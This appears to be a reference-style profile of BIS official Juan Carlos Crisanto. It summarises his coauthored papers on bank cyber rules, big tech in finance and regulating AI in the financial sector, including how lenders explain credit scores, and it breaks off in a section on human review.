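# Juan Carlos Crisanto: financial supervisor and Deputy Chair of the BIS Financial Stability Institute

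## Career and role at the Financial Stability Institute

Juan Carlos Crisanto is a Peruvian-trained lawyer and financial supervisor who works in Basel, Switzerland, as Deputy Chair of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI). The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and helps bank and insurance supervisors around the world apply international standards. Central banks own the BIS, which also hosts several of the bodies that write those standards. Crisanto has worked at the BIS since August 2001.

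His public record consists mostly of papers written with colleagues, including some on cyber security, big technology companies entering finance and artificial intelligence (AI). The papers are not binding, but they reach the central banks and financial authorities that make and enforce rules. Readers downloaded FSI publications 303,000 times in 2025, and officials from 169 jurisdictions attended its events, according to *2025 in review*, the institute's annual account of its work. A supervisor in a small country who has no specialists to ask about a bank's use of AI may well start with an FSI paper on what other authorities have done.

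### Education and work in Peru

Crisanto has an undergraduate degree in law from the Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú and a master's degree from the London School of Economics and Political Science. His official BIS profile, *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, lists both degrees but does not give the years or the subject of the master's.

Before moving to Basel, Crisanto headed the Regulation Department of Peru's Banking, Insurance and Pension Funds Authority (SBS). Tufts University's *Juan Carlos Chong*, a profile of another SBS official, gives the authority's longer name, the Superintendence of Banking, Insurance and Private Pension Funds. The SBS supervises all three sectors, while Peru's central bank, the Banco Central de Reserva del Perú, is a separate institution responsible for monetary policy. The two most recent Chairs of the FSI both came from central banks, but Crisanto's biographies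 record no central-bank post before he joined the BIS.

Agencies like the SBS do both prudential and conduct supervision. Prudential supervision aims to keep financial firms, and the system they form, solvent and working, while conduct supervision deals with how those firms treat their customers. If a bank uses a computer model to decide who gets a loan, a prudential supervisor worries that the model will underestimate defaults and leave the bank with losses it cannot absorb. Even if the model is safe for the bank, a conduct supervisor can still worry that it will unfairly turn down creditworthy applicants, or that nobody at the bank will be able to tell rejected applicants why.

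Some countries divide prudential and conduct supervision between agencies, as Britain does with its Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority. The SBS does both, and has a deputy superintendence for market conduct and financial inclusion, which is Chong's division, according to Tufts University. The FSI's work leans towards prudential supervision, since it mainly helps authorities apply standards for the soundness of banks and insurers. It sometimes covers conduct-related topics too, and in October 2025 it published a comparison of what seven authorities do for people's "financial health", meaning their ability to meet their financial needs and cope with shocks.

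### Posts at the BIS

Crisanto's first duties in Basel were to help supervisors put international banking standards into practice and to represent the FSI in working groups of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, according to *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, a profile on the website of ASIFMA, a trade association for Asia's securities industry. The Basel Committee sets international standards for banks, which each country must put into its own law. Over the years he held the posts of Technical Adviser and Senior Financial Sector Specialist, according to a profile from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), also titled *Juan Carlos Crisanto*.

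In 2012–13 Crisanto went on secondment to the Basel Committee's secretariat, which prepares the Committee's work. The Committee was then working on Basel III, the standards it had drawn up after the global financial crisis of 2007–09. Basel III requires banks to hold more capital that can absorb losses, limits their total exposures relative to that capital, and makes them keep enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of market stress.

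Part of Crisanto's job was to assess how the Committee's member countries were applying the package. A Basel standard has no force until a country legislates, and a government can agree to a standard in Basel and then write a weaker version at home. Comparing the national text with the agreed one reveals such differences. He also worked on guidance for supervising systemically important banks, which are so large or so closely connected to others that their failure would endanger the whole system.

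Crisanto's remaining area of work was the Committee's own governance. The Committee had operated without a charter from the 1970s until it adopted one in January 2013. Under the Charter, it has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members' commitment to carry them out. IAIS credits Crisanto with supporting the work that led to the Charter and to the Committee's Organisational Regulations. He contributed as a staff member, not as the Charter's author. The secondment moved him from helping countries apply standards to working where their representatives negotiate them.

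The date of his promotion to Deputy Chair is unclear because none of these three biographies gives it. The BIS still lists him in the post. The biographies are undated but fall into a fairly clear order, and they suggest that the post's duties have changed a good deal.

In the oldest profile, which is still on the BIS website, he manages the FSI's day-to-day activities and is mainly responsible for outreach and FSI Connect, the online learning tool for supervisors. On policy work, he carries out the Chairman's decisions. The ASIFMA profile probably comes next, because it refers to projects under Innovation BIS 2025, a strategy the BIS launched in 2019. By then he focused mainly on the FSI's policy and outreach work on technology, along with its training. In the newest profile, from IAIS, he runs daily operations and key strategic projects, oversees all the FSI's work on technology and innovation,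 and leads its activities on insurance supervision and its training programme for financial authorities.

Crisanto once carried out policy decisions and now has his own policy field, overseeing the FSI's work on technology. He writes papers on the subject, but the institute also publishes some that he did not write, including a September 2025 paper by four other authors on how regulators can deal with AI systems whose outputs are hard to explain.

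In November 2025, Crisanto, Johannes Ehrentraud, Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong published *Smart supervision*, his most recent paper in the FSI's list for that year. It concerns both technology and training, two of his responsibilities. They surveyed financial authorities on how they teach their staff about new technology and used the answers to build a framework. Under this framework, an authority ties training to its goals, encourages a culture open to innovation, uses written descriptions of the required skills to find gaps, designs courses to fill them and then checks whether the courses worked.

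Crisanto is deputy to Fernando Restoy, a Spanish economist and former Deputy Governor of the Bank of Spain. BIS's *Fernando Restoy* also lists earlier roles at Spain's securities regulator and on the supervisory board of the European Central Bank. Restoy became Chair of the FSI on 1 January 2017. BIS's *Fernando Restoy appointed as Chair of the Financial Stability Institute* (2016) gives his term as five years, but he has stayed well beyond that, as a BIS organisation chart (2026) shows him still leading the institute in June 2026. His predecessor, Josef Tošovský, had been Governor of the Czech National Bank. The BIS (2000) appointed Tošovský with effect from December 2000, eight months before Crisanto arrived, so Crisanto has spent his whole time in Basel under these two Chairs.

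Crisanto's views are found mainly in his papers. His BIS profile lists 14 publications, no speeches, and one video, from a February 2023 panel on big technology firms as suppliers to financial institutions. Restoy does most of the public speaking, and his profile lists 53 speeches.

### What the FSI does and what it cannot do

The BIS and the Basel Committee jointly set up the FSI in the late 1990s, after the Asian financial crisis. In March 1998 the BIS (1998) announced an institute that would hold seminars for senior policymakers, train the officials who carry out policy, and act as a clearing house for technical assistance. It focused at first on the Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, a list of 25 basic requirements that the Committee had published in 1997. According to Euromoney's *Prophet of Basle*, the essential aim was to help emerging countries bring their bank supervision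 up to those principles.

Sources give the FSI's founding year as either 1998 or 1999, and both have a basis. BIS's *About the FSI* gives 1998, the year the institute was announced. BIS's *2014 Programme* (2013), a catalogue of courses and meetings, gives 1999. The BIS (1998) named John Heimann of the investment bank Merrill Lynch as the first Chairman in December 1998, and he took up his duties on 1 February 1999.

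For a long time the FSI was mainly a training institute. The BIS catalogue for 2014 advertised more than 50 events a year and listed research and analysis well below the seminars and FSI Connect. In 2017, when the BIS announced an advisory board for the institute, it listed a series of papers, FSI Insights on policy implementation, ahead of the meetings and the online tool. The order of a list is weak evidence of a shift from training towards research, but the FSI's later output also suggests one. The series reached its 71st paper in December 2025, while the FSI held 34 events that year.

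Those 34 events drew 2,937 people from 315 institutions. Eight were high-level meetings for the heads of authorities, and 15 were policy implementation meetings for the senior officials below them. Five online courses trained nearly 2,000 more staff. FSI Connect, which is open only to the public sector, had 10,620 subscriptions at 288 authorities in 155 jurisdictions. Paper downloads were about 40% higher than in 2024, although the figure covers the whole back catalogue. Downloads do not show whether the papers were used, and there is no comparable count of authorities that changed a rule after reading one.

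Some of the institute's other projects fall in the field that Crisanto oversees. It keeps an online repository of more than 6,000 regulatory and policy documents on financial technology from all 63 jurisdictions whose central banks are members of the BIS, so that authorities drafting rules can see how others have worded theirs. It also runs an informal network for supervisors building digital tools for their own work, and in 2025 it surveyed the network's members about their use of generative AI. The institute also runs simulations of cross-border banking crises. Central banks, supervisors and deposit insurers from Northwest Africa took part in the fifth in February 2025.

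The FSI has no power over banks or governments, so it cannot fine a bank or oblige an authority to take its advice. The Basel Committee's members agree on a banking standard, each country writes it into law or regulation, and the national supervisor enforces it. The FSI mostly gets involved after the members have agreed, when it explains the standard, compares how countries have applied it and trains the people who will enforce it. The similarly named Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a separate body that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to the G20 group of large economies. The two appear close together on the BIS chart because the BIS also hosts the FSB's secretariat.

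The FSI does have access to people with such powers through its Advisory Board, which typically meets once a year to comment on the draft programme and help set strategic goals. The members in 2026 include Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the US Federal Reserve, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, and Erik Thedéen, who chairs the Basel Committee. Pablo Hernández de Cos, General Manager of the BIS, chairs the Advisory Board. He is to become president of the European Central Bank, as Blackburn (2026) reported in *De Cos to take over as ECB president*, so the Advisory Board will have a new chair.

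### The status of FSI papers

The FSI published 14 papers in 2025. Seven were FSI Insights, which cover practical questions of regulation and supervision and are meant to spread sound practice. Most compare several authorities' approaches to one problem before drawing conclusions. Five were FSI Briefs, which are short technical notes on current topics. The other two were Occasional Papers, which have a less strictly defined range of subjects.

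Each FSI Insights paper names the Chair as the person who authorised it and carries a disclaimer that its authors speak for themselves, and that the BIS and the standard-setting bodies in Basel may not share their views. The Chair's authorisation allows the paper to be published under the institute's name, but it does not make the recommendations BIS policy or a Basel standard, and banks are not bound by them. It is therefore a mistake to cite an FSI paper as evidence of what the BIS wants, although the BIS logo on the cover makes this a common temptation.

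*Smart supervision* has four authors, and a paper of that kind doesn't show who wrote which passage, who argued for a recommendation or who merely went along with it. Crisanto's name on the paper is good evidence that he finds these positions defensible, but weaker evidence of what he would write alone. They can safely be attributed only to Crisanto and his coauthors together.

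## Cyber security and big technology firms in finance

Before he wrote about AI, Crisanto worked with coauthors on cyber attacks on banks and the entry of large technology companies into finance. The two subjects overlap a good deal because banks increasingly keep their data and run their software on computers owned by a few technology companies. Most financial supervisors had no direct power over those companies when he and his coauthors began this work.

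### Two generations of cyber rules

Only a handful of jurisdictions had specific cyber rules for banks in 2017. *Regulatory approaches to enhance banks' cyber-security frameworks* (Crisanto and Prenio, 2017) compared four of them: Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Supervisors elsewhere disagreed about whether such rules should exist. Opponents pointed out that attackers change their methods faster than regulators change their rules, and that banks might work through a checklist instead of defending themselves. Supporters thought boards would put other business goals ahead of security unless a regulator made them pay attention.

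Crisanto and Prenio thought some rules were useful but wanted them to be broad, such as a requirement that a bank's board set a framework for cyber risk. They were wary of rules that name a particular technology, which soon goes out of date, or that set a fixed recovery time. A bank rushing to meet a deadline may restart its systems before checking that the intruder has gone.

The early rules typically required banks to write down a security programme, identify their most critical information, test their defences and report serious incidents. Some tests were elaborate, such as those in Britain's CBEST programme, where specialists work out which of a bank's systems real attackers would probably target and how, and then stage that attack. The programme was voluntary, but by August 2017 all but one of the banks on its list had gone through it.

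Six years later, *Banks' cyber security* (Crisanto, Pelegrini and Prenio 2023) covered the same four jurisdictions and 11 more, including Brazil, Kenya, Peru and the European Union. It divided the rules into two generations. The first concentrated on a process for managing cyber risk and on standard controls, such as limits on who can log in. The second is based on the assumption that someone will eventually break in, which security specialists call "assume breach". A bank must therefore be able to detect an intruder, contain the damage and recover. Regulators now ask for tested response and recovery plans, more specific incident reports and closer control of suppliers.

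If criminals lock a bank's files and demand a ransom, a first-generation rule mainly concerns the controls that should have kept them out. A second-generation rule also covers the response, including who decides to disconnect the infected systems and how the bank restores its data.

The idea and some of the rules predate 2023. In 2017, Crisanto and Prenio found the "assume breach" attitude among leading banks and advised regulators to give response as much weight as prevention. Regulators later moved in that direction, though the two papers don't show that the advice was the reason. One of the 2023 examples dates from 2013: Singapore's requirement that banks report an incident within an hour and explain its cause within 14 days. The two generations are better understood as a change of emphasis than as successive periods.

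The newer approach had also spread unevenly. Crisanto and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund survey of 51 emerging and developing economies, in which 42% had no dedicated regulation on cyber or technology risk and 68% of authorities had no specialist risk unit in their supervision department. Emerging economies that do have rules tend to set more detailed requirements, such as a simulated break-in every year. Crisanto and his coauthors suggest that detailed instructions help where specialists are scarce. They also warn against box-ticking but do not really settle how a supervisor with few experts can avoid it.

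In 2017 most authorities left it to each bank to make sure that its suppliers were secure, although US regulators could examine many of those suppliers themselves. By 2023 the important suppliers were cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. The cloud company secures the underlying system, but the bank must set up its own applications and access rights correctly, and mistakes in that set-up have caused various incidents. Small banks also have little power to negotiate contracts and may learn little about a provider's past failures, but supervisors still hold them responsible for the risk.

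Crisanto and colleagues doubted that this was enough when a few companies serve banks worldwide. They suggested that authorities consider an international oversight framework for critical suppliers, especially cloud companies.

### How a technology company grows in finance

Some of these suppliers also offer financial services. Big techs are large technology companies, such as Amazon, Google and Tencent, whose main business is outside finance. In *Big techs in finance*, Crisanto, Ehrentraud and Fabian (2021) wrote that finance was still a sideline for these companies, at about 11% of their revenues in 2018. They thought this could change quickly because of what BIS economists call the DNA loop, short for data analytics, network externalities and interwoven activities.

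In an online marketplace, the loop begins as new buyers and sellers make the site more valuable to each other. Their trades leave a record of who sells steadily and who pays on time. The company can analyse that record and offer a loan to a merchant who has no collateral and could not borrow from a bank. The merchant buys more stock, which attracts more buyers. Their purchases produce more data, which the company can use to improve the next service it offers.

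A company with hundreds of millions of users can also introduce them to a new service at little cost. Sesame Credit, a credit-scoring service from Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant, took 11 months to reach 100 million users. MYbank, an online bank in which Ant holds a 30% stake, offered loans that took three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involved. Chinese big techs processed payments equivalent to 38% of the country's GDP in 2018. The owner of a platform that large can influence which competitors reach customers and what data those competitors receive.

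Crisanto and colleagues concluded that a big tech firm could become "too big to fail" while its financial business still looked modest. But most of their examples of very fast growth come from China, and they acknowledge that big techs had expanded much less into finance in rich countries. The loop can produce rapid growth, but it may not do so everywhere.

### What separate licences can miss

All 11 big techs in the 2021 brief had a payment licence in at least one jurisdiction, and four owned all or most of a bank. Outside China, they generally lent through partnerships with licensed firms, and a company in such a partnership normally needs no licence of its own. But a licence covers a single legal entity or activity, and a big tech group contains many of both.

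Suppose one group runs a payment app, lends to the merchants who use it and rents cloud services to banks. The payment subsidiary has a licence and keeps its customers' money safe. The lending subsidiary finds borrowers and scores their credit using data from the app, while a partner bank provides most of the money. The cloud subsidiary needs no financial licence. All three businesses are lawful and may be well run.

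Then a faulty software update brings down the cloud service for two days. The app runs on it, so merchants cannot take payments, and some of them miss their loan repayments. The partner bank bears the loss. Shoppers may not be able to pay through their own bank either, if it rents from the same cloud. One supervisor had checked the payment subsidiary and another the partner bank, but neither was responsible for the group.

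The example is invented, but Crisanto, Ehrentraud and colleagues found most of these links in six real groups in *Big tech interdependencies* (2022). Amazon moved its retail business onto its own cloud service in 2011, and outages of that service in 2021 appear to have hit Amazon's shops as well as outside customers. Ant rented cloud services from Alibaba. As of June 2020, partner institutions underwrote or securitised about 98% of the loans originated on Ant's platform. Four companies controlled around 70% of the world's cloud market, and smaller groups such as Latin America's Mercado Libre used Amazon's cloud.

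Crisanto and his coauthors had to piece this together from prospectuses, annual reports and press coverage, since the groups publish little about their internal ties. The outages were real, but the link from an outage to financial instability is inferred from how the groups are built. Crisanto and his coauthors also accept that moving to the cloud may make an individual bank more resilient. A thousand banks might well have fewer outages on Amazon's computers than on their own ageing ones, but the banking system could still be worse off if those outages all came on the same day.

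In 2021, Crisanto and Ehrentraud condensed the argument for a general audience in *Finance & Development*, an IMF magazine. They described three dangers. A big tech company that earns fees on loans but bears none of the losses has less reason to choose borrowers carefully. Trouble in one part of a group can spread to another. Many financial firms may depend on the same few suppliers. They wanted regulators to act before a crisis, and compared this to building a fence at the top of a cliff instead of keeping an ambulance at the bottom.

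The 2021 brief offers authorities three options:

- **More entity-based rules.** These attach to a firm or group as a whole, whereas activity-based rules attach to a service, whoever provides it. Crisanto and colleagues saw a case for more of them in competition policy and in operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working through a disruption.
- **A special regime for big techs.** Authorities would monitor the risks that a group's activities create in combination. They would need much more information from the companies and an objective definition of a big tech, which the brief admits could be difficult to write.
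- **Closer cooperation.** Financial, competition and data protection authorities would work together at home and across borders, drawing on the "colleges" in which supervisors from several countries already oversee an international bank.

By 2022, Crisanto and colleagues had taken a firmer position, writing that the risks justified specific entity-based rules, preferably at group level. They advised supervisors to work through the firms they already licensed until such rules existed. For example, a supervisor could ask a payment company which of its systems belong to its parent, or map which banks use which cloud provider.

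In February 2023 Crisanto chaired a session on big techs as critical suppliers to financial institutions at a conference in Basel, according to the conference programme, *Big techs in finance* (BIS, 2023). The panellists were officials from the Swiss financial regulator, the European Commission and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, and a policy executive from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Financial institutions' dependence on big techs has since widened beyond the cloud, as Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) found in *Unpacking the AI supply chain* that big techs were gaining influence over every layer of inputs to AI.

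### The case for "same activity, same regulation"

Many people in the debate instead wanted to rely more on activity-based rules, under the slogan "same activity, same regulation". A customer whose payment goes missing loses the same amount whether a bank or an app is at fault, so both should face the same rule. Consistent rules also leave firms less room to exploit gaps between types of licence.

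Fair competition is a large part of the argument. In a January 2021 speech, *Public policy for big techs in finance*, Agustín Carstens, then General Manager of the BIS, described how big techs must follow the rules for each financial service they offer, while banks must also meet prudential requirements that affect all their services. Supporters of equal rules for the same activity can also appeal to fairness to oppose a special regime for big techs. They can argue that size alone harms nobody, that a company should not face extra rules because it won customers with a cheaper service, and that such rules might protect established banks from a useful competitor. Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper* reports that some BIS researchers called such activity-based regulation a good starting point.

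Crisanto and colleagues replied that the same activity can carry different risks. A bank that lends out its depositors' money can collapse if they all want it back at once. A closed-end fund can make the same loan without that danger because its investors cannot withdraw their money on demand. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, went further, arguing that neither type of rule need produce a level playing field when the aim is to contain systemic risk. If they are right, equal treatment is a poor basis for financial stability rules, though it remains a worthwhile goal for competition policy.

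Crisanto and his coauthors would keep activity-based rules and add to them, so the disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. For misleading loan terms or money laundering, it is hard to see why the provider's size should matter. Their case is the stronger one where harm comes from a combination of businesses. Even there, a supporter of activity-based rules could reasonably answer that supplying cloud services to banks is itself an activity that can be regulated. Regulating it would address much of the danger in the example of the three businesses, but not the lending subsidiary's use of payment data or a parent company's risk-taking at its financial subsidiaries' expense.

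### Rules for a whole group

Crisanto was one of several people at the BIS who argued for entity-based regulation. The 2021 brief cites Carstens's speech and a paper by Fernando Restoy, the FSI's Chair, for its main recommendation. Restoy had found little room to equalise requirements further without harming more important goals, according to Finadium's *FSI targets bigtechs with call for “entity-based” regulation*. Others at the BIS then developed the proposal in two papers that Crisanto did not write.

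In *Regulating big techs in finance* (2021), Carstens, Claessens and colleagues added concerns about market power and data. They argued that regulators had designed payment licences for small money-transfer firms, whereas two companies now handled 94% of China's mobile payments. They also pointed out that EU rules required banks to share payment data with big techs but did not require big techs to share their own data in a similarly usable form.

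In the second paper, *Big tech regulation*, Ehrentraud, Evans and colleagues (2022) turned the general case into two designs, segregation and inclusion. They thank Crisanto for comments. Under segregation, the group in the example would have to separate its payment and lending businesses from the rest and limit the data and technology they share with it. This would contain a failure but could also remove the information that made the loans possible. Inclusion would let the group stay integrated and make the parent company responsible for governance, treatment of customers and resilience across the whole group. Capital requirements would play a smaller part than they do for banks, because most of the risk comes from how the group operates. The paper describes segregation as simpler and bolder, and inclusion as better tailored to the risks.

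In *Big techs in finance*, his keynote at the Basel conference, Carstens (2023) also listed a "restriction" approach, which relies on outright prohibition. ThePrint reported that he acknowledged a practical obstacle to group-wide rules, because privacy and competition regulators already oversee these companies and no single authority is the obvious leader. Outside the BIS, Sebastian Mack also supported group supervision. Writing for the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, he saw a gap in European financial rules and wanted the EU to update its supervision of financial conglomerates to cover big techs.

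China has come closest to such a regime. A company there that holds two or more types of financial institution above certain sizes must apply for a financial holding company licence and then meet capital requirements for both the parent and its financial subsidiaries. The EU's Digital Markets Act, now in force, places duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms, but its purpose is competition. A separate EU law covers critical technology suppliers to finance. In the United States, the big tech competition bills that Congress considered in 2021 did not become law.

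## The 2024 paper on regulating AI in finance

Crisanto's main paper on AI, *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, came out on 12 December 2024. He wrote it with Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong, who were also at the BIS, and Cris Benson Leuterio, who was at the Philippine central bank. They examined whether existing financial rules are adequate for AI and concluded that the rules already cover most of the issues it raises, but that authorities may need to add guidance in six areas.

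### Evidence on how banks and insurers use AI

The paper updates a 2021 study by Prenio and Yong on what regulators expected of firms that use AI. The four authors read newer guidance from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also reviewed industry surveys and spoke to financial firms and authorities. They focused on banks and insurers. They did not say how many firms they spoke to.

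Most of the uses described in the paper were internal, such as summarising documents. Customer chatbots and tools for spotting fraud and money laundering were also common. HSBC estimated that its tool for detecting money laundering found two to four times as many suspicious activities as its old system, with 60% fewer alerts. Firms were more cautious about generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, especially in dealings with customers. Some had banned it while they worked out safeguards.

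Crisanto and colleagues called the data on AI use in finance "anecdotal at best" and blamed this largely on the lack of an agreed definition of AI. An authority that defines AI broadly may count simple statistical models that banks have used for decades. They wanted authorities to agree on a definition first, so that surveys in different countries would measure the same thing. The poor data also slightly weaken their own argument, because it is hard to be sure that AI brings no new risks without knowing where firms use it.

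### The case against a separate rulebook

Crisanto and colleagues began with risks that had worried supervisors long before AI, including bad loans, unfair refusals, and herding, in which many firms act alike and sell the same assets at once. They thought AI could make such problems worse, particularly model risk, the risk of loss or harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Staff can't easily judge whether a model is sound if they can't see how it reaches its results.

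They then compared financial regulation with the AI guidance that governments have written for the whole economy. That guidance has a few common themes, chiefly reliability, accountability, transparency and fairness, and newer versions put more weight on privacy and security. Financial rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already cover these themes in broad terms. For example, supervisors expect a bank to test its models and make its board responsible for them, whether or not those models are called AI.

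Most financial authorities also prefer technology-neutral regulation, which requires the same outcome whatever technology a firm uses. If a lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, it must do so whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision. Such a rule needs no definition of AI and does not go out of date when the technology changes. Crisanto and Prenio gave a similar reason in 2017 for keeping cyber rules broad.

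Crisanto and his colleagues therefore called the need for separate and comprehensive AI rules in finance "arguable". But they saw a drawback in leaving things as they were, since firms might put off large investments until they knew what future rules would allow.

Few authorities had written such rules by late 2024. Among those that the four examined, only Qatar's central bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on financial firms' use of AI. Others, including those in Singapore and Hong Kong, had published high-level principles, while British authorities had explained how existing rules apply. Most respondents to a survey of 49 jurisdictions by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, planned no new rules on AI in finance. This could mean that they thought existing rules were enough or that they had decided to wait and see.

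A bank can face AI-specific duties even if its financial supervisor has issued none. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies across the economy, and its high-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. Financial authorities may have to enforce parts of such laws, which is one reason Crisanto and his colleagues thought these authorities might need to clarify their own rules.

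### Whether generative AI brings new risks

The paper is inconsistent about generative AI. Crisanto and colleagues write in their conclusion that financial institutions' use of AI does not currently appear to present new risks. But the abstract on the paper's web page, BIS's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024), makes an exception for generative AI, which may create "hallucination and anthropomorphism risks". Hallucination is the production of false or inappropriate answers, and anthropomorphism is users' tendency to treat the system as human.

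The body of the paper falls between the two. A table of risks lists hallucination under model risk, alongside older problems such as outdated training data. A box describes the risks of generative AI as mainly an extension of existing model risks, but calls those related to anthropomorphism "unique".

The table is more convincing than the abstract on hallucination. A chatbot that invents the terms of a mortgage is producing a wrong output, which model risk has always covered. Anthropomorphism fits less neatly into model risk, since a customer may follow bad advice because the chatbot has a friendly voice and seems to understand the problem. A bank that tested only the accuracy of the answers could miss this danger, though rules against mis-selling would cover some of the harm.

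Even when a risk fits a familiar category, the familiar checks may not work. A traditional model gives the same result whenever it receives the same data, but generative systems include some randomness and may answer the same question differently. A bank therefore has to test them repeatedly and decide how much variation it can accept, even if the rule requiring the test is old.

### The six areas

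Crisanto and colleagues wanted authorities to check their existing rules in six areas and, where necessary, clarify them, revise them or write new ones. They gave priority to uses of AI that carry high risks or could seriously affect customers.

Governance comes first. A firm's board and senior managers remain accountable for what its AI does, but the firm also needs to decide who is responsible at each stage, from design to daily use. In lending, one person or team might own the model, another might build and test it, and loan officers would use its results. The rules may also need to specify when a human should step in.

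The second area is expertise, without which none of this works. Directors need to know enough to challenge decisions based on AI, and the firm needs staff who can check the system independently of the people who built it. Authorities could state what skills they expect a firm to have before it extends AI to its core business. They would not expect a firm to hire data scientists for low-risk uses of a language model.

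The advice on model risk depends on a country's existing rules. Authorities that have general rules on managing models could add guidance on explaining AI. Others have rules only for the models that banks use to calculate their capital, or mention models briefly in broader risk rules. Crisanto and colleagues suggested that these authorities consider rules for every type of model a firm uses.

Data is the fourth area. Rules on privacy, information security and models each cover part of it, so authorities should look for gaps between them. A lender needs to know where its data came from, whether it can legally use that data and whether the data is biased. It also needs good records so that it can later explain a decision, or judge whether new information from a customer should change the decision.

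The fifth area covers new players and business arrangements. Technology companies that lend may follow different rules from banks, and some also supply AI to the banks they compete with. The earlier case for entity-based rules was based on this kind of combination. Partnerships add another difficulty because a customer may deal with one company while another makes the decision.

The last area is third-party providers, outside companies that supply financial firms with services such as cloud computing or AI models. Under indirect oversight, a financial authority relies on the firms it supervises to manage the risks from their suppliers. Under direct oversight, the authority supervises the suppliers itself. In *Managing cloud risk*, Prenio and Koh described the indirect approach as the prevalent one for cloud companies in 2023. Crisanto and his coauthors questioned that approach in their cyber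 security paper the same year, because so many banks rely on the same few companies.

In the 2024 paper, Crisanto and colleagues thought AI strengthened the case for direct oversight because the large AI suppliers are also the large cloud companies. They did not recommend it everywhere, and noted that it would depend on each authority's legal powers.

### A refused loan

Crisanto and colleagues tested these ideas on underwriting, in which a lender or insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and what to charge. Underwriting is central to lending and insurance, and a wrong decision can hurt the firm or the customer. Their discussion is general, so the example that follows is invented.

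A shopkeeper applies for a loan in a shopping app. The app sends the application to a partner bank, which runs it through a scoring model from an AI company. The score is too low, the bank refuses the loan, and the app displays a short message saying so.

The shopkeeper will probably complain to the app, which may be the only company she has dealt with. *A two-sided affair*, an FSI paper from October 2024, says customers now reach banking services "often without a bank in sight". The app's owner can tell her what information it passed to the bank, but not how the bank used it, and the owner may not be covered by financial regulation at all. The bank typically makes the credit decision in these partnerships, but Crisanto and colleagues found it unclear who should make sure that the customer gets an explanation and a way to appeal.

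The bank has a better claim to be the one that answers, because it made the decision and its board is accountable for the model, whether the bank built or bought it. In the United States, a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even when it uses a complex algorithm, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022. The bank can easily tell the shopkeeper that her score was below its limit, but it has to explain the model to tell her why the score was low.

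### How a bank can explain a score

Explainability is the degree to which people can be shown how an AI system reached its output. A traditional scorecard is easy to explain because the applicant gains or loses a set number of points for each answer. A complex model may combine thousands of values in ways that no one can follow by inspecting the model. Banks can limit a model's complexity from the start or use techniques that analyse its decisions afterwards.

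One such technique is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, either as a whole or only around a single case. For the shopkeeper, the bank could make many slightly altered copies of her application, with a little more income in one and a little less debt in another, and run them all through the complex model. It would then fit a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which details most affected the results for applications like hers. But it only imitates the complex model, which may have reached its result in another way.

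Shapley values instead divide a result among the factors that produced it. Suppose the model puts an average applicant's chance of default at 10% and the shopkeeper's at 18%, and she differs from the average only in her income and her missed payments. If the bank enters her income first, the estimate rises by 3 percentage points to 13%, and her missed payments then add 5 points to take it to 18%. If the bank enters the missed payments first, they add 7 points and income adds 1. Each factor's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, so income gets 2 points and missed payments get 6, which together make up the 8-point gap. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software often estimates the averages.

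The shopkeeper may have little use for these numbers. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Managing explanations* that a counterfactual, which states the change that would have altered the decision, may serve ordinary customers better. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been 15% lower.

All these techniques have limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and that an explanation can sound plausible but be misleading. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. Even an accurate explanation doesn't make the decision fair. If a Shapley value shows that the shopkeeper's postcode lowered her score, the bank still has to decide whether it should use postcodes.

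Crisanto and colleagues wanted authorities to help by defining basic concepts and describing what a good explanation technique should do. Even the basic terms are used inconsistently. They cite a US standards agency's distinction, in which explainability concerns how a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns why. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

It is also uncertain how many banks use these tools. Crisanto and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority (EBA) survey in which 40% of respondents used Shapley values. The figure comes from the EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), which reports on a consultation that drew only 14 responses, eight of them from associations. The consultation concerned models for calculating banks' capital, not for approving loans, and the EBA advised caution about the findings. The 40% cannot be a share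 of the 14 respondents, because five would be 36% and six would be 43%, so the percentages may count mentions of each method. They suggest that Shapley values were the most popular tool in a small group, but are weak evidence about lenders in general.

A bank could avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a simpler model. Crisanto and colleagues describe a trade-off in which complex models often perform better but are harder to explain. But the loss in performance from using a simpler model may sometimes be small. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used Shapley values to pick the 10 most useful features in data from Lending Club, an American lending platform, then trained transparent models on those features alone. These models performed about as well as a complex benchmark, with 88.5% fewer features. The result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that a bank should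 try a simple model before accepting one it can't explain.

Some firms would prefer regulators to focus less on explanations and more on whether the results are fair and lawful. Checking results can reveal that a model rejects too many applicants from one group, which an explanation of a single decision might never show. But the shopkeeper would still not know what to correct or whether to appeal.

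### Human review and its cost

AI guidance often calls for human involvement. A person may take part in each decision, or may supervise the system's design and review its performance later. Some guidance also expects firms to let customers appeal and supply further information.

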